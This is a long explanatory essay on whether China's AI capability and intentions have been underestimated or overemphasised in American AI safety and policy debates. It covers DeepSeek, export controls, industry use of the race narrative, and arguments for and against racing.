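# Has China been underestimated or overemphasised in debates on AI safety and policy?

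## What the dispute is about

China is the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence, and debates about AI safety and regulation have included China for most of a decade. American positions on regulation, chip sales and, lately, whether to slow research down rest partly on beliefs about what Chinese companies can build and what the Chinese government wants. Critics of these debates usually complain either that China is underestimated or that it is overemphasised, and the two complaints seem to contradict each other.

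In 2025, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed catastrophic risks from AI, argued that the forum's prominent voices had consistently underrated China. Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, made the opposite complaint in May 2026 in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It argued that technology companies and investors had promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and ward off regulation, and that Washington had come to treat the race as fact. It acknowledged that some of the promoters sincerely believe what they say.

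The complaints have different targets. The LessWrong contributor was writing to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, organisations and forum writers concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Transformer was concerned with policy circles, meaning the legislators, officials, think tanks, commissions and lobbyists who shape AI policy, here mostly in Washington. Both complaints could therefore be correct, since forum writers may have underestimated Chinese laboratories while lobbyists overemphasised them. The two groups overlap, though. Transformer traces the American restrictions on chip sales partly to officials who had overlapped at a think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. The same foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

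### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Because models keep improving, a Chinese laboratory can match what the best American model could do six months earlier and still fall short of the current frontier. A good part of the dispute is over whether to call this catching up or staying behind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, so people who disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI may be disagreeing about what the term means. According to Transformer, the dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that companies will reach AGI by scaling, which means training language models with ever more processing power. Several prominent Chinese scientists think that a system must first have a body and act in the physical world. The usual Chinese term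 translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a specific endpoint.

Compute is the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ranked it as the most important ingredient of frontier models in a policy paper of May 2026, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. Compute is also the ingredient that the United States can most easily withhold. Export controls are the American rules that limit the sale to China of advanced chips and of the machines that make them, and the case for them is simple enough. Washington can't do much about how many engineers or power stations China has, but American companies and their allies dominate the supply of the best chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a former White House technology adviser speaking for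 Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. (Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it isn't a neutral witness.)

The controls have gaps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. China also has its own restrictions, and has in effect blocked imports of one Nvidia chip that the United States approved for sale, to push its companies towards domestic alternatives.

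The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, while the leading American companies mostly don't. Open release has made Chinese models popular in many countries, including the United States, but it hasn't made them lucrative. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast essay from 80,000 Hours, reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Open weights also matter to the safety debate because a developer can't recall a model once other people have copies of it.

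### A dated outline

- 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter post from the early ChatGPT period, gives its goal as making China the "major AI innovation centre in the world" by 2030.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
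- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people abroad had heard of, released its R1 model on the day Donald Trump returned to office. Later that month Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 17 July. The company called it the world's largest open-weight model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Ten days later Moonshot published the weights, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026).
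- September 2026: Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. His three steps were independent evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support and President Trump refused, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.
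- 30 November 2026: Amodei followed with principles for legislation. They included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
- Late 2026: The United States tightened its chip controls again, and the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said that training of its models would slow.

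### Four things people may be underrating or overrating

People apply the terms "dismissive" and "overemphasised" to at least four different things: the attention China gets, the capability of its models, the intentions of its government and companies, and the danger its success would bring. The two criticisms are therefore not always opposites.

Attention is the easiest to measure, since one can count mentions. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with at least one in every policy proposal. But a count can't show how many mentions would be right. Thirty might be too few if Chinese laboratories were about to overtake American ones and meant to do harm. Any claim that China gets too much or too little attention therefore depends on a judgement about capability, intention or danger, which writers often leave unstated.

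How capable Chinese models are is largely a matter of fact, but the answer varies by task. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks, but that an independent British test found it far behind in cyberattack and defence, and that it also lagged in mathematics. People also bring in factors other than the models themselves. In her December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, breaks down what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of arguments that use Chinese progress as a reason against regulation in the United States. Some of these arguments concern what goes into AI, such as engineers, electricity and data, and others concern what happens after a model is built,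 such as sales and adoption. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that spare power doesn't much help a laboratory that is short of advanced chips.

China's intentions are harder to establish, partly because "China" can mean the Communist Party leadership, an economic planning ministry, a giant such as Alibaba or a start-up such as DeepSeek. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, but the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention it, according to Transformer. Wanting good AI is also different from wanting to reach AGI first. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", which Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, lists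 as efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines.

People most often skip the judgement about danger, as if it followed from the others. But a person could think Chinese models are as capable as American ones and expect little harm from it, or think they are well behind and still regard any narrowing of the gap as an emergency. Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI will shape the rules for it, and that democracies should be the ones to do so. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but doubts that anyone has shown how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination.

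Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made all four claims within a few lines of *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He complained that many people "count them out" (too little attention). He thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet woken up to AGI (no intention so far) but had a clear path to becoming competitive once it did (latent capability). He also held that authoritarian states could use superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for world conquest (extreme danger). A reader can accept his claim about world conquest and still reject his claim that China has a clear path to becoming competitive.

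Someone can overestimate China on one of the four and underestimate it on another. Suppose an analyst in 2024 believed that Beijing had ordered a crash programme to build AGI first, and also that Chinese laboratories, lacking the best chips, could never come near the frontier. If the critics of the race story are right about Beijing, and Kimi K3 is representative of what the laboratories can do, this analyst overestimated China's intention and underestimated its capability.

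Some commentators are hard to place on one side of this dispute. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom many on LessWrong follow, judged China capable of "extremely high quality world-class followup" once it had a clear target and orders from the government, but wrote in the same comment that there was no race because China was not investing the money. A journalist defending his own record quoted the comment in the replies to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, and conceded that the part about Chinese interest and investment had held up less well after DeepSeek. Navigating AI Risks objected that China was getting too much attention, since Americans kept citing it as a reason not to regulate. It also wrote that export controls "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips to train the next generation of AI systems. The objection may well still hold, but the prediction about chips has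 held up badly.

In Washington, the judgements are usually combined in the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for decisive AI superiority that one of them must win. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the usual form, in which AGI is the finishing line, the first country to cross it gains a permanent advantage, and the only rational policy is to accelerate at home and deny chips to Beijing. The narrative holds only if China is close, is trying to build AGI, and could turn a win into lasting dominance. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was strong evidence of what a Chinese company could build but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state was aiming for.

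### Where the positions part

Some people think China has been underestimated, and point to confident predictions that Chinese AI would not matter and to the Chinese models that followed. Others think the threat has been exaggerated, and look at who benefits from the exaggeration. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hold a third view, that China deserves its central place in the debate because its laboratories are close enough, and its government dangerous enough, for a lead over it to matter a great deal. This view is compatible with a strong concern for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a larger lead partly because he feared that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution.

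The disagreement affects how far the United States might slow AI development. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, above all China's. On that reasoning, the room for an American slowdown depends on how far behind China is. Alberto, writing in September 2026, thought China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. In the same month Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported his remark for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and cited Chinese experts who believed that both American camps wanted to contain China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the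 premise that Chinese progress would continue regardless, on the grounds that Chinese laboratories benefit considerably from following American ones, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would therefore have less to learn from.

People with these views disagree on questions that evidence can at least narrow: how much attention China receives and from whom, how far its models trail and whether the gap is shrinking, whether its government or its companies are trying to build AGI first, and how accurate earlier judgements of Chinese AI were. They also disagree on a point of reasoning, namely whether someone who becomes convinced that the debate leans one way should therefore revise their estimate of China itself.

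## The case that China has been underestimated

In 2023 a well-informed person could give good reasons why Chinese AI would stay far behind. The United States had cut off China's access to the best chips, and the Communist Party seemed unlikely to tolerate chatbots that it couldn't reliably censor. Within two years Chinese companies were releasing models that came close to the best American ones. People who think the debate has underestimated China argue that signs of this progress were visible beforehand, that most of the mistakes were underestimates, and that the people who made them still think in much the same way.

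### The accusation on LessWrong

A self-described game theorist used their first LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, to accuse the forum's members of failing to revise their beliefs about China when new evidence came in. Members place great value on revising beliefs in this way, which they call updating.

An appendix lists what the author calls bad predictions. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A contributor called Eva_B wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI. The list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, and the journalist Garrison Lovely. In a shorter list, the author credits four people with good predictions or an open mind. The author concludes that forum members underestimated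 China's technical ability, the priority it gave to AI, and its capacity to make progress despite close state involvement.

The author thought this mattered for strategy. Anyone who had called for a pause on the assumption that only Western laboratories counted would have to reconsider, because an unsafe system might come from a developer that Western rules don't reach. The author complained that nobody had published a post-mortem.

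The pattern is harder to establish than the author suggests. The appendix has no section for people who overestimated China, so it can't show whether people underestimated China more than they overestimated it. It also mixes claims about what Chinese laboratories could do with claims about what the Party wanted, and DeepSeek's models are mostly evidence about the laboratories.

### Which statements failed

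Eva_B's essay limited its claim to reaching AGI mainly by scaling language models, a qualification that the appendix leaves out. The essay also made a testable prediction that either Chinese language models would stay weak, or a company would release a powerful one, the model would cause a political scandal, and the government would shut it down. DeepSeek did release a powerful model, and a few weeks later its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had a seat at a meeting with Xi Jinping, as Gordon recounts in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (2025).

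Leahy's case is less clear. He replied that when he recorded the podcast, two years earlier, only American companies were stoking the race, and that others had joined since. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and is blamed when one comes in 2008. That is a fair defence of a remark about the present, but people usually ask about risk to learn what is coming, and a forecaster who saw no trouble ahead in 2006 would get little credit. One commenter who asked the author to stop badgering Leahy still thought the prediction had turned out wrong.

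Lovely, the journalist who partly accepted Gwern's comment, has the best grounds for complaint. His article in the appendix criticised a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, after one of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely pointed out that the commission's 793-page report contained no evidence for this, and added that he was not asserting the opposite. DeepSeek's success has no bearing on whether the report contained such evidence, though Lovely did think it had made the Party more interested in AGI. One commenter read the Yudkowsky quotation as saying that the Party preferred narrow AI it could control, which DeepSeek doesn't refute either.

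Another commenter argued that China was only following quickly, "which I think everyone expected". But Eva_B's essay argued that the shortage of chips would widen the gap over time, and people with no connection to the forum had thought much the same.

The author also overreached, claiming in the comments that China had "obviously caught up" and might be winning. Lovely replied that DeepSeek had perhaps improved what a developer could get for a given cost, but hadn't advanced the frontier of capability.

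The author tested the charge that nobody had updated mainly by asking people in the thread. When Leahy didn't answer a follow-up question, the author wrote "ok cool, so no update!", and another member objected that Leahy obviously had updated. Lovely had updated publicly, at least in part. Writers on the safety side also took up the subject later in the year. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the competition layer by layer and expected China to do best in applications. It found no strong evidence, in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2, that China uses compute more efficiently. The post engaged with the evidence, but it was hardly the admission of error that the author wanted. Nobody in the thread produced a review of the community's old forecasts, so the narrower complaint about missing post-mortems holds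 up.

### What surprised people about DeepSeek

DeepSeek published two important models within about a month. V3, from December 2024, was a conventional language model trained on large amounts of text. To make R1, released on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, in which developers reward a model for correct answers so that it learns to reason step by step. OpenAI had shown o1, the first prominent model of this kind, the previous September, and R1 roughly matched it.

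V3 had attracted little public attention. R1 came with a free app that topped the download charts, and on 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The next day American technology stocks lost more than $1 trillion. President Trump welcomed the Chinese advance (Nolan, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 an "impressive model", especially for its price (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman, Nvidia and Trump weigh in on Deepseek's market impact*, 2025).

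DeepSeek's low reported cost alarmed investors. The company put V3's final training run at about $6 million, when some American rivals had spent tens or hundreds of millions. But that figure excludes most of the spending that leads up to a final run. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, cites outside estimates closer to $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs.

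Even the headline figure for the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was close to what one should have expected, as Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. A model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have become three to four times cheaper to train by then, and V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which accounts for another factor of about two. Together, these make V3's expected cost roughly an eighth of Sonnet's. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $40 million, for example, an eighth of that is $5 million, about what DeepSeek reported. Amodei was defending export controls in the same essay, but apart from the cost of Sonnet, the calculation doesn't depend much on trusting him.

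The new development, he wrote, was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving. Before OpenAI released o1, its staff told senior American officials that they thought the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later DeepSeek caught up. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, told a conference that nobody at OpenAI had expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that insiders underestimated China, because OpenAI had correctly predicted how long its lead would last but hadn't expected a Chinese company to close it first.

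Policy analysts were more struck by DeepSeek's chips. According to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the conventional wisdom had been that huge computing budgets gave American companies a decisive advantage, which export controls would protect. In *DeepSeek* (Froman 2025), which collects comments from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi described two reactions to the apparent failure of this view. "Downplayers" thought that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, while "hypers" thought that it had shown it could cope without them. The first explanation implies that people had overestimated how well the controls worked, and the second that they had overestimated how much the controls would hurt Chinese developers.

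Some people were also surprised that the models were openly released. One LessWrong commenter recalled that the forum had expected something closer to a secret Manhattan Project than to models anyone could download. The models' absolute capability was less surprising. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and R1 matched a product that OpenAI was already selling.

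Albergotti (2025) reported in *The real DeepSeek revelation* that specialists had admired DeepSeek for most of a year, and that OpenAI's head of global policy had talked of a "Sputnik moment" more than two weeks before the market fell. He concluded that the market had misunderstood the industry, and that nobody in AI was mistaken about how close China was. Mulligan's account makes that hard to accept. Gordon writes that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised, but he also quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, as saying, "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong".

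Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had changed his mind before R1 was released. He told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that the United States was ahead of China, and told another in November 2024 that it was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In a Bloomberg interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind until it produced rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". He may then have gone too far the other way. He told the second Harvard audience that Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own, but two months later Amodei described Huawei's best chips as substantially less capable than Nvidia's. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025) reports a more measured revision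 at CSIS, which by March 2025 considered it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two.

### Why people may have guessed low

One proposed cause is that few Western commentators read Chinese. According to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Liang had discussed his technology and strategy in a long Chinese-language feature in July 2024, and had been accumulating Nvidia chips since 2021. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated an interview with him that November, according to its review *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. Language may therefore explain some months of ignorance, but English readers could have caught up before R1 was released, and most didn't. Even Ding, who follows Chinese sources professionally, was wrong.

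It's also easy to exaggerate how clear the signs were. A World Economic Forum article (2025) argued that state plans, public money and lenient early rules had made rapid progress "all but inevitable". But the state plan dated from 2017, and Gordon notes that the Chinese models that followed ChatGPT were generally worse than it, even in Chinese. A forecaster who relied on the plan alone would have been wrong for some years before being right. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that, before V3, the correct prediction would have been that some unknown Chinese laboratory would appear from nowhere and do something great, which is the kind of claim careful forecasters tend to avoid.

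There is better evidence that people underestimated China because they saw it as a copier. Gordon opens with the saying that the United States innovates and China iterates, and Ding said he had misjudged China's ability to produce cutting-edge breakthroughs. Freethink's *How DeepSeek rewrote the rules of the AI race* finds the same picture in Aschenbrenner's essays, in which Chinese laboratories advance mainly by espionage. R1 does little to refute this image, since it essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done, but V3 is a better counterexample. Amodei, who had no reason to flatter DeepSeek, credited its engineers with genuine innovations in efficiency, including a more extreme use of "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a model for each piece of text. Even if China were only copying, the image would be misleading, because a country that needs only five months to copy an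 advance is a serious competitor.

Confidence in export controls is the best documented of the causes, since Schmidt described his own. He said that he and others knew software would leak, but "we figured you could constrain hardware". Part of the mistake was about timing. IGCC points out that controls take time to work because they don't affect chips a country already has. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what Amodei guessed the big American companies had. According to him, some were models that the rules still allowed, others had probably arrived before a ban, and some were likely smuggled. People who expected the October 2022 controls to stop Chinese laboratories by 2024 expected too much too soon, though they were right that chips mattered.

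The last proposed cause is wishful thinking. Someone who wants the West to pause has a reason to hope that China isn't competing, and Eva_B's essay ended by telling companies that cited a Chinese race to stop. Another commenter guessed that opponents of a race had been "a bit lazy" about publicising DeepSeek in the weeks between V3 and R1. There is little other evidence for this explanation. A conclusion that suits its author may still have come from the evidence, and the wish to pause can't explain why Schmidt and OpenAI, who didn't share it, made similar mistakes. It may help explain why the forum was slow to discuss those mistakes.

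*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs in summer 2026, adds a cause that the LessWrong author didn't consider. Farrell Gregory, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote it with a co-author, and both want the United States to compete harder. They accept that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but still think the shock exposed complacency. They say Americans judge the contest by benchmarks, data centres and the date of AGI, and seldom by adoption, which China emphasises. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70 per cent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027, and mentions neither competition nor America. The two writers argue that China came to dominate other industries by selling good-enough products very cheaply, so Americans who expect Chinese models to remain second-best and cheap are "primed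 to be surprised once again".

The argument is plausible for trade and industry, though targets in a government plan may not be met. The article's own figures also show that the chip shortage is real. Guizhou, a province chosen for its data centres, has about a quarter of the AI computing power that Elon Musk's company xAI has at a single site in Memphis. The argument has less force against the AI safety community, because its members worry mostly about the most capable systems, and a country could put adequate AI into every factory without building one of those.

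## The case that the China threat has been overemphasised

Most people who hold this view accept that DeepSeek and Moonshot make good models, but object to what American companies and politicians have used Chinese progress to justify. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about the rhetoric of an AI race since at least 2018, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him in support of its argument that such a race would endanger everyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article, so he and Transformer shouldn't count as independent sources.

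The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, has made a related complaint for years. Its *US-China AI Race* describes industry and national security figures using the supposed race to resist regulation of American technology companies, while the government moved quickly towards more state support for large-scale AI.

### How companies and officials used the race

Worry about China spread in American technology and defence circles in 2017, after Beijing published its AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In November Eric Schmidt told a security conference that China would catch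 up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements. He seems to have overestimated China then, and to have underestimated it later, when he thought it was two years or more behind.

Technology companies soon used the argument against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His prepared notes, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier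 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, recounts how opponents of regulation later used the race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Some of these measures were only loosely connected to who builds the best AI.

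Others wanted the government to spend more. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which had many members from industry, reported in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Two companies that had pressed for more spending to counter China did well in this period. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, won one worth $249 million. Their warnings may not be why they won the contracts, since the Pentagon might have wanted the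 software anyway.

By 2024, opponents of AI regulation were also using competition with China to argue against safety laws. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives. In March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI wrote that state rules could undermine national security. OpenAI also presented the freedom to train on copyrighted work as a security matter.

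In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects some of the arguments for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade association called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Abiri calls appeals to China "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". But Congress didn't enact the moratorium, which suggests that such appeals are less powerful than these descriptions imply.

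The argument has since moved into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also set up two super PACs, though Transformer gives no example of either using China as an argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, did use that argument in Facebook and television advertisements in 2025. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still writing about the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

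### The argument from interests

Critics conclude from this history that warnings about China deserve little weight. Their argument is roughly that the people who give these warnings gain from them and use them to support opposite policies, such as selling China fewer chips and selling it more, so the warnings don't depend on evidence about China.

Much of the record supports the first step. Altman wanted government money, Zuckerberg wanted to avoid a breakup of his company, and Palantir and Scale AI wanted contracts. Sometimes the policy came before the evidence. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right, but Trump had campaigned on revoking the order and done so without knowing about R1.

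Other cases are less clear. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages over $1.5 billion. That looks suspicious, but anyone who sincerely believed his essays would have wanted to buy those shares. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, was not selling chips or software when he warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind everywhere. Abiri answers that politicians also gain, because they prefer simple stories. That may be true, but nearly everyone has an interest if wanting a simple story counts as one, so the argument no longer helps anyone decide whom to trust.

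The second step depends mostly on chips. Under President Biden, officials argued that the United States had to restrict China's access to advanced chips to win, and Anthropic agreed. Under Trump, Sacks argued that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia makes much the same argument. These positions match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia and the software company Oracle lose a large market when Washington restricts exports, as the AI Now Institute points out, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the change of policy similarly, arguing that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for customers abroad.

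But people can share a true belief about China and still reach opposite policies because they disagree about something else. Transformer describes one such disagreement, over how close AGI is. The Biden officials thought it was close and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first, so even a short delay to China was valuable. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right, neither country is about to gain lasting dominance this way, and market share matters more than a short delay. The two sides also disagree about whether a shortage of American chips holds China back or pushes it to make better ones. Both sides could hold these positions after weighing the evidence on China carefully.

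Nvidia and Anthropic do still each give advice that suits their own sales. That is a good reason to discount what they tell the government about whether export controls work, but a weaker reason to doubt their shared belief that China is a serious competitor. Their agreement doesn't confirm that belief either, since both companies benefit when Washington takes China seriously.

Critics can't show that the threat is small by showing that warnings about it are self-serving, because a self-serving claim can still be true. OpenAI had the same motive for talking about China in 2017 and in 2025. The 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project seems to have been a sales pitch with little behind it. But when the company's head of global policy spoke of a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, before the stock market had reacted to DeepSeek, he was pointing to a real development.

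Rendall and colleagues make the point more carefully, saying that the technology industry's lobbying resembles past cases in which groups "with privileged access to information" and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is the best-known American example of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Privileged access matters because outsiders can't check the claim, so exaggeration is probably easier on some points about AI than on others. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, so a lobbyist who overstated its capability would risk being found out. Almost nobody outside Beijing can check what the Party leadership privately intends, and Altman's 2017 claim was also hard to check because it was about a secret project.

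### The case against racing, whoever recommends it

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, put less weight on motives and argue that the race has no finish line. The Americans won the space race by landing on the Moon, but a country that builds the best AI this year has to do so again next year to keep its lead. To win permanently, it would have to use its temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson write that officials should say so openly if this is what they mean by winning.

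They also think that leads in AI don't last, because knowledge spreads. Google published the design that modern language models are based on, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but releasing it showed competitors such as DeepSeek that such models were worth building. An American company that speeds up may therefore speed up its Chinese rivals too.

They concede two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Countries have kept their leads in both for decades because the knowledge is hard to write down and the factories are enormously expensive. The second example weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because companies train frontier models on chips made with those machines. Part of the American lead in AI therefore depends on an industry where, by their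 own account, leads last. They answer that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. That was a reasonable reading of early 2025, but it fits less well with late 2026, when Tencent's president said that training of its models would slow after Washington tightened the controls again.

The other objection to their view is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one if it happened fast enough. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would limit the process. They may be right, but nobody has observed such a process from start to finish.

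Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and they think this makes a race very dangerous. The United States might lose, a country that feared defeat might start a pre-emptive war, and companies in a hurry might build something that nobody can control. The two groups of critics want similar policies, but they disagree about whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage.

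Abiri asks a narrower question, whether deregulation would deliver the security that its supporters promise. He calls the idea that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three assumptions: that speed buys a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that racing without safeguards makes the country safer. He challenges the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. His argument depends on Chinese laboratories being good, because he claims that an American lead disappears too quickly to be worth any sacrifice of safety. He therefore agrees about China's capability with the LessWrong author who complained about underestimation, so the debate doesn't divide neatly into people who underrate China and people who overrate it.

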